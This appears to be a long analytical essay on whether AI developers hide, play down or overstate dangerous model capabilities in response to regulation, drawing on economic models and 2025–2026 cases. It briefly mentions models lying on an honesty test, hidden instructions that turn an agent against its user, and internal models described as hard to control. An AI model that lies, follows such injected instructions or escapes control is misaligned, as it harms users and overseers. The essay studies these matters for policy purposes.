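In the top row, if the developer tests, it gains 20 if the result is clean and loses 100 if it is not. If it doesn't test, it loses something only when the model is dangerous and outsiders find out. Without the ratchet cost, the same developer would test and report the result. It would also test if the law let it withhold bad results, but the public would then hear only about clean ones. The developer would still know if its model was dangerous and could quietly add some protection.

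There is little evidence about how often AI developers skip tests for this reason. A test that nobody ran leaves no record, and a developer can nearly always say that it lacked the time or the money. Most known cases are about whether an existing test still counts.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, describes one such case at Google. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had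 run further evaluations and that these showed the update was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

If Google ran the further evaluations, it merely published late. A company that wanted to hide a capability from regulators would also gain little from a seven-day delay. A rushed launch explains the episode at least as well as concealment does.

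In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its policy appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear.

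Under OpenAI's interpretation, the lack of a good test helped the company, because nobody can show that a model has an ability they cannot measure. But OpenAI had published the cybersecurity rating that raised the issue, and a company trying to conceal a dangerous capability would not have done that.

### Weak elicitation

A developer that does run a test can still get a low score by putting little effort into it, for example by giving the model too few tools, letting it give up early, or marking an answer wrong because of its format. Criminals would have a strong reason to fix these problems, so the score understates what the model could do for them.

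Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the evaluation reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by June 2025. He concluded that reported capabilities were substantially, and sometimes massively, lower than true ones. His examples, including one from Meta, compare a company's own score with a later or independent one.

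| Developer and test | Company's first score | Other score | Source of the other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research tasks (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR, using its own methods |
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers, with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind, AI research tasks | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Google DeepMind, after allowing several attempts |

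Anthropic also tested a newer model, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24. The improvement from one model to the next was a tenth of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results for the same model. Anthropic wrote that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for the difference.

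Meta correctly concluded that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but its test could not support that conclusion. The same test might have given false reassurance about a stronger model.

The Google DeepMind example depends on how many tries a model gets. A model that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it in any of ten tries, reasoning that a 10 percent success rate can probably be raised a lot with little effort. It later gave models one attempt at its AI research tasks, as OpenAI did.

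The fairer method depends on the task. A hacker can often try again easily and will notice when an attack works. Someone growing a virus may need weeks for each attempt and may not know whether it succeeded. A regulator would learn a lot about the danger of hacking from a score based on the best of ten tries, but less about the danger of someone growing a virus.

Stein-Perlman calls his own examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large errors happened at three companies, but not how common such errors were. They are also weak evidence of motive, because nearly every mistake in elicitation lowers the score. A missing tool or a formatting problem, for instance, hardly ever makes a model look more able than it is. A careless developer and a dishonest one would therefore both report scores that are too low. Google DeepMind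 raised its own score almost fivefold by recalculating it, which a company trying to hide the ability would have had no reason to do.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) later reviewed what developers reveal about their methods in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They checked the description of each chemical or biological test against a list of what outside experts need to know. For 16 of the 23 criteria they scored, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. No report met any of the other seven. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, included a sample question, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

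The amount of detail varied even within a company. OpenAI's account of one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, but its account of another met 8 of 22. Google DeepMind's report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. These were some of the most detailed reports available at the time. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published too little to compare, including some with no report on their flagship model.

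One of their examples shows how the format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments and asked it to pick the one right answer from a list. It scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to find every right answer, which is much harder. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling, so it could not show that the newer model was better.

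A reader who saw only OpenAI's version would have thought that o3 was no more dangerous than its predecessor in this respect. But SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can't have ignored it. For another biology test, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions and said so clearly. The company seems to have been inconsistent rather than biased towards low scores.

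Reed and colleagues mention several innocent reasons for incomplete reports. Testers sometimes have very little time before a launch. A sample question about biological weapons may be dangerous to publish, and published questions can leak into the training data of later models. Companies also share many details privately with government institutes, so officials may know things that a public report leaves out.

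Publishing more about methods would not rule out under-reporting if the checks on those methods were weak. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares companies' safety practices, thought that disclosures still fell short. They also found that the outside experts who reviewed companies' work were not truly independent.

### Favourable interpretation

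After testing a model, a company has to decide what the scores mean. In the reports from spring 2025, several companies published high scores and concluded that their models were not dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that they usually didn't explain why.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI did not explain how these results supported "on the cusp", or what result would have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. For hacking, OpenAI cited its models' limited success at professional-level exercises. One of its systems had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have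 been too high.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six chemical and biological tests and may have equalled them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version. Readers of Google DeepMind's report could not have known how the model compared with experts, although the company had not misreported anything.

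Anthropic changed how it treated one biology test from one model to the next. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said scores on this test were already so high that it would no longer accept the test as proof that a model was safe. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it did not mention this and wrote that they scored below the test's threshold. The omission may have been an oversight, but it favoured the company.

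There is a case for setting thresholds high. A reader who commented on Stein-Perlman's review argued that short test questions, unlike real work, do not require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes. On this view, a model could beat experts at answering questions and still be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon. The laboratory trial described by CSIS, in which access to AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the work, gives this argument some support. A company that sets a high threshold should still include its reasoning.

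xAI published its score and then decided that its limit did not apply. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a programming model with a score of 71.9 percent and explained that the rule wasn't meant for programming models. Another of its models later scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

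Lying is a tendency rather than a capability, but the case shows how a developer might respond to a limit it has set for itself. A developer whose model scores 49 percent against a limit of 50 resembles the company that stops hiring at 49 employees. A single score could easily be a coincidence. If many models clustered just below a limit, their developers would most likely be trying to avoid the fixed burden of crossing it.

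The best evidence of what goes on inside a company comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of safety policy in 2023 and began working full-time on Anthropic's policy in January 2025. His February essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes what happened as Anthropic prepared for its next thresholds, which covered more advanced weapons and automated AI research.

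Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed either threshold would have needed protection against government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would reach these thresholds within two years. So the staff who assessed the models knew that finding a model dangerous could be "extremely damaging to the company", and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good because other developers would carry on.

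He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". Anthropic rewrote the policy on the day the essay appeared, and GovAI also lists this incentive among the company's own justifications for the rewrite.

Karnofsky's account carries some weight because it does not flatter his employer. However, he had been pushing to replace the policy for about a year, which gave him a reason to dwell on its faults. His statement that nobody made unreasonable calls is also hard to check. People who work under pressure often don't notice that it has influenced them, and he was judging his own colleagues.

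The account is strong evidence of an incentive to under-report, but the incentive he described came from a pause already written into Anthropic's policy, not from a ratchet. In terms of the condition for hiding, he described a very large fixed threshold cost, S, and a small benefit of openness, B. He did not say that anyone feared Anthropic's reports would lead to new laws or stricter rules.

The protections that Anthropic's old policy required were not entirely fixed because, as GovAI points out, an escape clause let the company lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. GovAI thought that using the clause would also have created a perverse incentive, since Anthropic would have had to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot.

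Competition can create this kind of pressure even when regulators don't. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

### When Anthropic could not rule the danger out

By contrast, in May 2025 Anthropic activated a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping novices with chemical or biological weapons was low. It had not shown that the risk was high. According to Karnofsky's essay, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that it was in February 2026, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial.

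The safeguards were a burden. Anthropic had to add filters to its products to catch dangerous requests, keep the filters cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, and make sure that partners selling its models used them too. It also limited how much data could leave its computers, to make its models harder to steal. Karnofsky was not sure that this effort was the best use of people's time.

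If Anthropic had only wanted to look safe, it could have waited for proof that the model was dangerous, and it would apparently have waited at least nine months. Its rules help explain why it didn't, because they required safeguards unless the company could show that the risk was low, so uncertainty counted against the model. If the rules had required safeguards only after someone proved the danger, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to do nothing.

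The consequences of reporting a capability probably mattered as well. Karnofsky thought protecting against misuse was demanding, but that Anthropic could do it while continuing to develop and sell its models. He felt the pressure at the next thresholds, which might have stopped the company altogether. One company's experience can't prove a general rule, but it fits the idea that developers are more willing to report a dangerous capability when they can bear the consequences.

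Anthropic also applied the new safeguards selectively, to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic did not properly explain how it knew Sonnet 4 was safe enough. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

### Silence about released models

The largest count of missing results comes from China. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026.

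| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases for which a company apparently published something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

These figures show a very large gap in public reporting, but they don't show how much of it comes from results that companies didn't publish and how much from tests they never ran. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies could have tested privately. The total also makes the gap look somewhat worse than it is. Nine companies released an average of 95 models each, so most can't have been flagship products, and a small model for a narrow purpose may not need a test for weapons knowledge. The count also goes back to 2021, when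 few developers anywhere published such tests. On the other hand, a "safety result" can be about something much milder than a dangerous capability, so fewer than 31 releases may have had published results on dangerous capabilities.

Fear of stricter rules could explain some of this silence, but so could the lack of any reward for publishing. The figures don't show why the companies said so little, because they include no similar count for American companies and no comparison of Chinese companies before and after a change in the law.

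A firm that doesn't disclose something to the public may still report it to the government. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised several safety practices that Chinese rules require, including incident reporting. They thought these rules made Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some measures.

Some test results do not name the model. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, describes the work of a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has kept most of the results anonymous. The institute works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and anonymity may be why they agree. If so, the companies object more to being named in bad results than to being tested,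 as one would expect if they feared any kind of consequence, from lost customers to closer attention from officials.

Outsiders can sometimes test for what a developer leaves out. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that Z.ai had reported no results on agent security, which is how well a model resists hidden instructions, for example in an email, meant to turn it against its user. CAISI ran its own tests and published the results, so Z.ai's omission didn't keep the information from the US government for long. That information concerned a weakness in the model, though, rather than a dangerous capability.

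### Silence about internal models

Outsiders can't run their own tests on a model that never leaves the company, such as the far stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released by November 2026. People who described these models to Mills said that they were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that researchers had not found a technical solution. Some thought companies should stop training new models.

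Outsiders depend on the developer to disclose information about an internal model. Anthropic's new risk reports, for example, cover internal models, but GovAI notes that they do so only when Anthropic itself determines that the models could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Anthropic also runs the tests and interprets the results.

Still, the two companies have not hidden that such models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. By publishing those results, the companies showed every government that they had something much better than their products. The public has no comparable account of what each of these models can do with a computer network or a biological virus.

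Keeping a model internal to hide it from regulators would be expensive, because the developer would give up sales. A developer that cared only about avoiding stricter rules would do better to release the model and keep its worst test results private. That argument is weaker for a model that speeds up the developer's own research, since the developer then gets much of the benefit without selling anything. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

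A company may also say little to keep secrets from rivals. A detailed report on an internal model would show competitors how far ahead the company was and perhaps how it got there. The law also requires little public disclosure. In California, developers send risk summaries about internal use to a state office, so they can comply without informing the public.

### Looking for a response to expected rules

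None of this evidence shows a developer deliberately hiding a dangerous capability because it expected a report to bring stricter rules. Karnofsky's account shows an incentive, but it came from Anthropic's existing policy. The Chinese figures and the reviews of company reports show gaps in reporting, but carelessness, haste or the lack of a legal duty could explain them just as well.

The clearest case of a developer adapting its documents to a law is Anthropic's response to California's Senate Bill 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it instead of submitting its more detailed safety policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. She interprets this as an attempt to minimize legal commitments. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep experimenting with an ambitious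 policy without risking a fine each time it fell short. In either case, it was responding to a law that had already passed, and it limited what the state could enforce rather than what the state could learn about its models.

Detecting a ratchet would take a different kind of evidence. Amano and Ohashi looked for a jump in the quality of Japanese televisions after the government had fixed the standard. A similar jump in reported AI capabilities would be weaker evidence, because new models are better than old ones anyway. Also, no government has fixed its AI rules firmly enough for developers to stop worrying about the next revision.

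A more promising approach would compare how hard a developer tries on two tests of similar skills. Developers have good commercial reasons to get the highest programming scores they can, and much of the same skill goes into hacking. If a company gave its model better tools and more attempts at programming than at hacking, that would suggest it wanted a low hacking score. If the difference grew when stricter rules looked likely and shrank when they didn't, fear of those rules would be the natural explanation. But the comparison would require a full record of the tools, attempts and computing power used in each test, and Reed and colleagues found no such record in any of the three reports they examined.

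Testimony could be more direct evidence. Karnofsky said exactly which consequence people at Anthropic had in mind when they assessed a model. A first-hand account of a similar discussion about a possible law, or an internal message citing such a law as a reason to test less, would be much better evidence of a ratchet than any number of missing results.

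## Why developers also reveal or overstate capabilities

Developers volunteer a lot of alarming information about their own models, even though doing so could lead to stricter rules for them. Some may want to warn people, but disclosure can also benefit the developer.

### When silence looks suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding bad news can be self-defeating. Both studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. The same reasoning can apply to a developer and a regulator.

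Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be harmless, worrying or dangerous. A regulator that knew which it was would require no safeguards for a harmless model, $60 million of safeguards for a worrying one and $120 million for a dangerous one. If no developer publishes its results, the regulator has to go by the average and requires $60 million of safeguards from every developer.

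The developer of a harmless model can escape this by publishing. The regulator then knows that the remaining models are either worrying or dangerous, and raises its requirement to $90 million. The developer of a worrying model would then rather publish and pay $60 million. That leaves only the dangerous models, so the regulator requires the full $120 million from any developer that stays silent, and a developer gains nothing by hiding. Economists call this unravelling.

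The pressure to disclose works only if the regulator knows that a silent developer has something to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some bad news stays hidden when outsiders can't tell whether a firm has any news. Suppose that six of twelve developers never tested their models, while the other six found two harmless models, two worrying ones and two dangerous ones. The developers of the dangerous models keep quiet, and the regulator can't distinguish them from the six that didn't test. The right level of safeguards for these eight models averages $75 million, so each developer of a dangerous model saves $45 million by hiding its results. If only one developer in ten had skipped testing, the average would be $105 million and hiding would save $15 million.

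AI is closer to Dye's case. Silence is so common among the Chinese releases SemiAnalysis counted that a regulator can learn almost nothing from one more silent release. For unravelling to start, a developer must also prove that its model is harmless, which is much harder than proving that it is dangerous. Unravelling also requires a regulator willing to impose safeguards on developers that have reported nothing, but most rules impose them only after someone finds a danger.

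Unravelling probably works better for skills that customers want. Buyers expect a developer to test its model on programming, and a good score is easy to demonstrate, so they are likely to assume a missing score is a bad one.

### Wanting to look able

A machinist hid his speed because a manager who learned of it would cut his rate. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) studies an employee whose pay instead rises when others think he is able. His employers pay him each year what they expect him to produce, based on his past results, so good results raise his later pay even if no contract mentions a bonus.

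Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employers see an unexpected $10,000 of profit as a sign that a manager is worth $4,000 a year more. If he gives up his weekends to earn the extra profit, employers who can't see this will credit his ability, and he gains $4,000 a year. In Holmström's model, employers know that managers do this and allow for it, so they aren't fooled on average. But a manager who kept his weekends free would look less able than he is, so he has to keep working them. In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of the mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

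Laffont and Tirole note that, unlike in the ratchet, several employers compete for the worker. Once they learn that he is able, they have to bid against one another for him.

An AI developer has reasons both to hide and to reveal what its model can do. Governments may impose stricter terms on the developer when they learn of the model's capabilities, while customers and investors offer it more money. Holmström found that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely the employee's interest in his reputation matches the employer's interest in profit. Similarly, a developer's wish to impress customers helps a regulator only if the skills that impress them are also the dangerous ones. This is often true of hacking, but much less so of biological weapons.

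Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that developers benefit from alarming test results. For example, a finding that a model can scheme or plan supports a company's claim to be on the way to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which outside testers get access to a model and which results to feature in its documentation. Leicht also thought the press rewarded drama over precision, since a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in half.

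When Leicht wrote this, no jurisdiction required a model to pass specific tests before release, so an alarming result brought publicity with only minor regulatory consequences. After the government's response to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, developers could no longer assume the consequences would be minor.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. Altman had an obvious interest in belittling a competitor's model, and in August his own company issued a similar warning about Astra. But people without a competing model were sceptical too. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, advised readers to disregard nearly everything AI companies claim until someone can verify it independently. The Star's *Fears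 of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, the head of a software security firm, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the alarm went beyond the evidence.

Independent tests soon supported part of Anthropic's claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and called the model a step up from earlier ones.

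Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together, finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means working out how to use them in an attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well, but they were partly relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

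The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations together recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

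Anthropic may have overstated how much the model improved at finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them was real. The announcement may still have been marketing, because a true warning can also attract customers.

If Anthropic's warning was marketing, it was expensive, because the company gave up sales by restricting access and the government later forced it to withdraw two models. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, describes the June episode as the White House believing Anthropic's warning. That account leaves out the jailbreak that prompted the order, but it does describe a risk any developer takes by exaggerating, which is that officials may take a claim literally even if customers discount it as advertising.

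Exaggeration also makes honest warnings less useful. If every developer calls its newest model dangerous, people learn to discount such claims, as employers in Holmström's model discount hard work. A developer that describes a dangerous model without exaggeration may then seem to have a weaker product, and officials may ignore its warning.

### Rules that hurt competitors more

A developer may even want stricter rules if they would cost its competitors more. Puller models this possibility for firms that can develop cleaner technology. The regulator announces a standard, the firms decide how much research to do, and the regulator then revises the standard based on the results. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

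When a firm makes clean production cheaper, the regulator tightens the standard and the firm's costs rise again. This is the ratchet effect. The tighter standard also raises costs for competitors that lack the technology, and some of their customers may switch to the innovator.

Puller worked through one example with a single firm and another with two. When the regulator could not commit to a standard, the single firm did no research, and society got 83 percent of the benefit that the best possible policy would have brought. With commitment, it got 98 percent. When two firms competed, society got 99 percent even without commitment. Each firm had a reason not to hold back, because the other might innovate and then benefit from a stricter standard.

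This protection depends on keeping the technology from competitors and on how much the firms' compliance costs differ. When 80 percent of each firm's technology leaked to the other, both stopped innovating. When one firm's basic compliance costs were roughly two to three times the other's, the regulator's freedom to tighten the standard could lead the low-cost firm to innovate more. By showing that a very strict standard was affordable, that firm could drive its competitor out of the market. When costs differed only slightly, the regulator preferred a looser standard that kept both firms competing. Puller warns that such results depend on the assumptions made about costs and demand.

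The chemical company DuPont may be a real example. It spent more than $400 million developing replacements for CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals that were common in refrigerators. Smaller manufacturers were far behind. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, and planned to start its own phase-out a year early. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said the difficulties in the negotiations were "all who was going to gain an edge over who".

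The oil company Unocal was more selective about what it revealed. In 1991 it showed California regulators that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply, and the state adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's research. Unocal had not mentioned that it was seeking patents on the new gasoline. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patents.

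For an AI developer, the equivalent of the cleaner technology is cheap, effective safeguards. Suppose a stricter rule would cost a leading developer $100 million but bring it $130 million of business from competitors that could not comply. The ratchet cost, R, in the condition for hiding would then be negative, and the developer would have a reason to report a dangerous capability even if nobody rewarded it.

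Several critics suspected leading American developers of this motive in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that these developers were warning about risks just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage. Many of the Chinese models are "open-weight", which means anyone can download and run them. Their developers cannot recall copies or filter users' requests, so a rule requiring controlled access would effectively ban such models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

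Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that American models had no detailed safety standards yet. American developers therefore had a chance to influence the standards that their Chinese competitors might have to meet.

Some of the critics had interests of their own. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the American companies' September appeals for slower AI development to a desire for market dominance. Nvidia, which defended the use of Chinese models, sells chips to companies that run them.

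Anthropic's position on Chinese models is also evidence against the charge, though only weak evidence. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and favoured targeted controls based on capability and the risk of misuse. Such controls would cover Anthropic's own models, but they could still help the company if it found compliance easier than its competitors did.

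Stricter rules can benefit a developer only if they also apply to its competitors. Puller assumed one standard for the whole industry, but the Commerce Department's June order covered only Anthropic's models. A developer that expects a similar order against itself cannot hope to gain from it.

### Warnings that speed up a competitor

The same competitors can also give a developer a reason to keep quiet. Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. A rival laboratory also sees the warning and learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing ahead riskier. But it also learns that the first laboratory may have made a breakthrough, which makes catching up more valuable.

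In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with evidence of danger have a lead that the rival could still overcome. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance of such a lead is at least 60 percent. A warning is worth 4 units to the laboratory, including 3.25 from an outside reward such as a subsidy. Preparing the warning costs from 0 to 12 units. If the rival then speeds up, a laboratory with a lead loses 3 units and one without a lead loses 1.

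If the rival never reacted to warnings, laboratories with and without a lead would warn equally often. The chance of a lead after a warning would then be 70 percent, high enough that the rival would want to speed up. But if the rival always sped up, many laboratories with a lead would stay silent, and the chance of a lead after a warning would fall to about 44 percent, too low for speeding up to be worthwhile. In the only stable outcome, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, and the chance of a lead after a warning is exactly 60 percent.

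At that point, 18 percent of laboratories with a lead give a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. Two laboratories with the same evidence and the same preparation cost of 3 units would behave differently if only one had a lead, because that one would have more to lose.

A larger reward encourages both kinds of laboratory to warn. If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, a larger share of warnings would come from laboratories with a lead. The rival therefore speeds up more often, until enough of those laboratories stop warning to bring the share back to 60 percent. The next table applies Ding's formulas to the same example.

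| Outside reward | Laboratories with a lead that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The last column compares the risk of an accident with the risk if nobody could give warnings. The changes are small partly because only a fifth of projects produce evidence of danger. Up to the point where the rival speeds up after every warning, doubling the total value of a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a race, so the number of races quadruples. An official who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all true, and might conclude that the subsidy was working.

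In this model, warnings given without an outside reward always make the world safer. An accident would hurt the laboratory too, so it warns only if the extra protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A reward can lead it to warn even when the danger from the rival is greater. Ding counts publicity as a reward, so a developer that warns partly for marketing reasons could make the world less safe even without a subsidy.

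Ding then lets laboratories report confidentially to the defenders, without the rival seeing. In the example with a reward of 3.25, a confidential report provides two-thirds as much protection as a public one. Even so, the share of laboratories with a lead that report at all rises from 18 to 31 percent, and about a third of those that report do so confidentially. The rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, instead of 61 percent. If it sped up more often, every laboratory with a lead would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. Allowing confidential reports makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

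Reporting a capability confidentially avoids alerting competitors, but it doesn't remove the ratchet effect. If the people who receive the report can also tighten the rules, a developer may still prefer to say nothing.

There is some evidence that developers react to one another in this way. Ding notes that OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave defenders access to its cybersecurity models. But the programme had existed since February, and the public record does not show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had published test scores with the warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Mythos's strength from the warning alone, as the rival does in Ding's model.

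The result also depends on the rival having a chance to catch up. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival, so the leading laboratory would have a reason to disclose it.

### Who should hide and who should advertise

No published model combines all these motives with the ratchet effect. The predictions in this table are therefore this reference's own.

| Developer | What it finds | Predicted behaviour | Main reason |
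|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with good safeguards | A hacking skill that defenders would pay for | Advertise it, perhaps too strongly | It gains customers, and stricter rules may cost competitors more |
| Leader whose rivals are close behind | The same skill in an unreleased model | Report late or in confidence | A public warning could speed up the rivals |
| Maker of open-weight models | The same skill | Advertise programming scores and say little about hacking | Rules on access could end its main business |
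| Any developer | A model that could help build biological weapons | Test lightly or keep quiet | Few lawful customers will pay for the skill |
| Weaker developer looking for investors | Modest progress | Overstate it | It has no lead to protect and needs to look able |

The record fits some of these predictions better than others. The two most prominent warnings of 2026, about Mythos Preview and Astra, both concerned hacking. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview even though it had close rivals, and in 2025 it adopted costly safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous. A developer's concern about harm, or its earlier promises, can evidently outweigh these motives.

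A developer may also want to give investors and regulators different impressions. Investors pay for broad ability and future growth, while safety rules usually depend on whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The company can therefore tell investors how fast its technology is improving and tell regulators that its current model is still below the threshold, and both statements may be true.

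The conflict is strongest for automated AI research, which investors hope for and many safety policies treat as a danger. Anthropic told securities regulators in November that it had met its threshold for this capability, the day after a company document had concluded that its newest released model did not meet it. The disclosure may not have been strategic, since companies that sell shares can face lawsuits for leaving out important facts. Safety regulators can read public filings, so a developer that plays down a capability to them risks contradicting its own prospectus.

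## Disclosure rules that lower the cost of reporting

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator can stop firms from hiding their efficiency by promising not to use what it learns. A safety regulator can't sensibly make that promise, because it asks developers about dangerous capabilities so that it can act on what they report, such as a model that could help build a weapon.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a reporting system for the United States. In one of its imaginary success stories, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure, and it tells the government. Officials confirm the finding and work with the company to find and patch the flaws the model could exploit. Policymakers also impose new security requirements on American AI developers. A year after the patching,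 an adversary attacks with a similar model and achieves very little. The public is safer, but a developer reading the story would notice that an honest report led to stricter rules.

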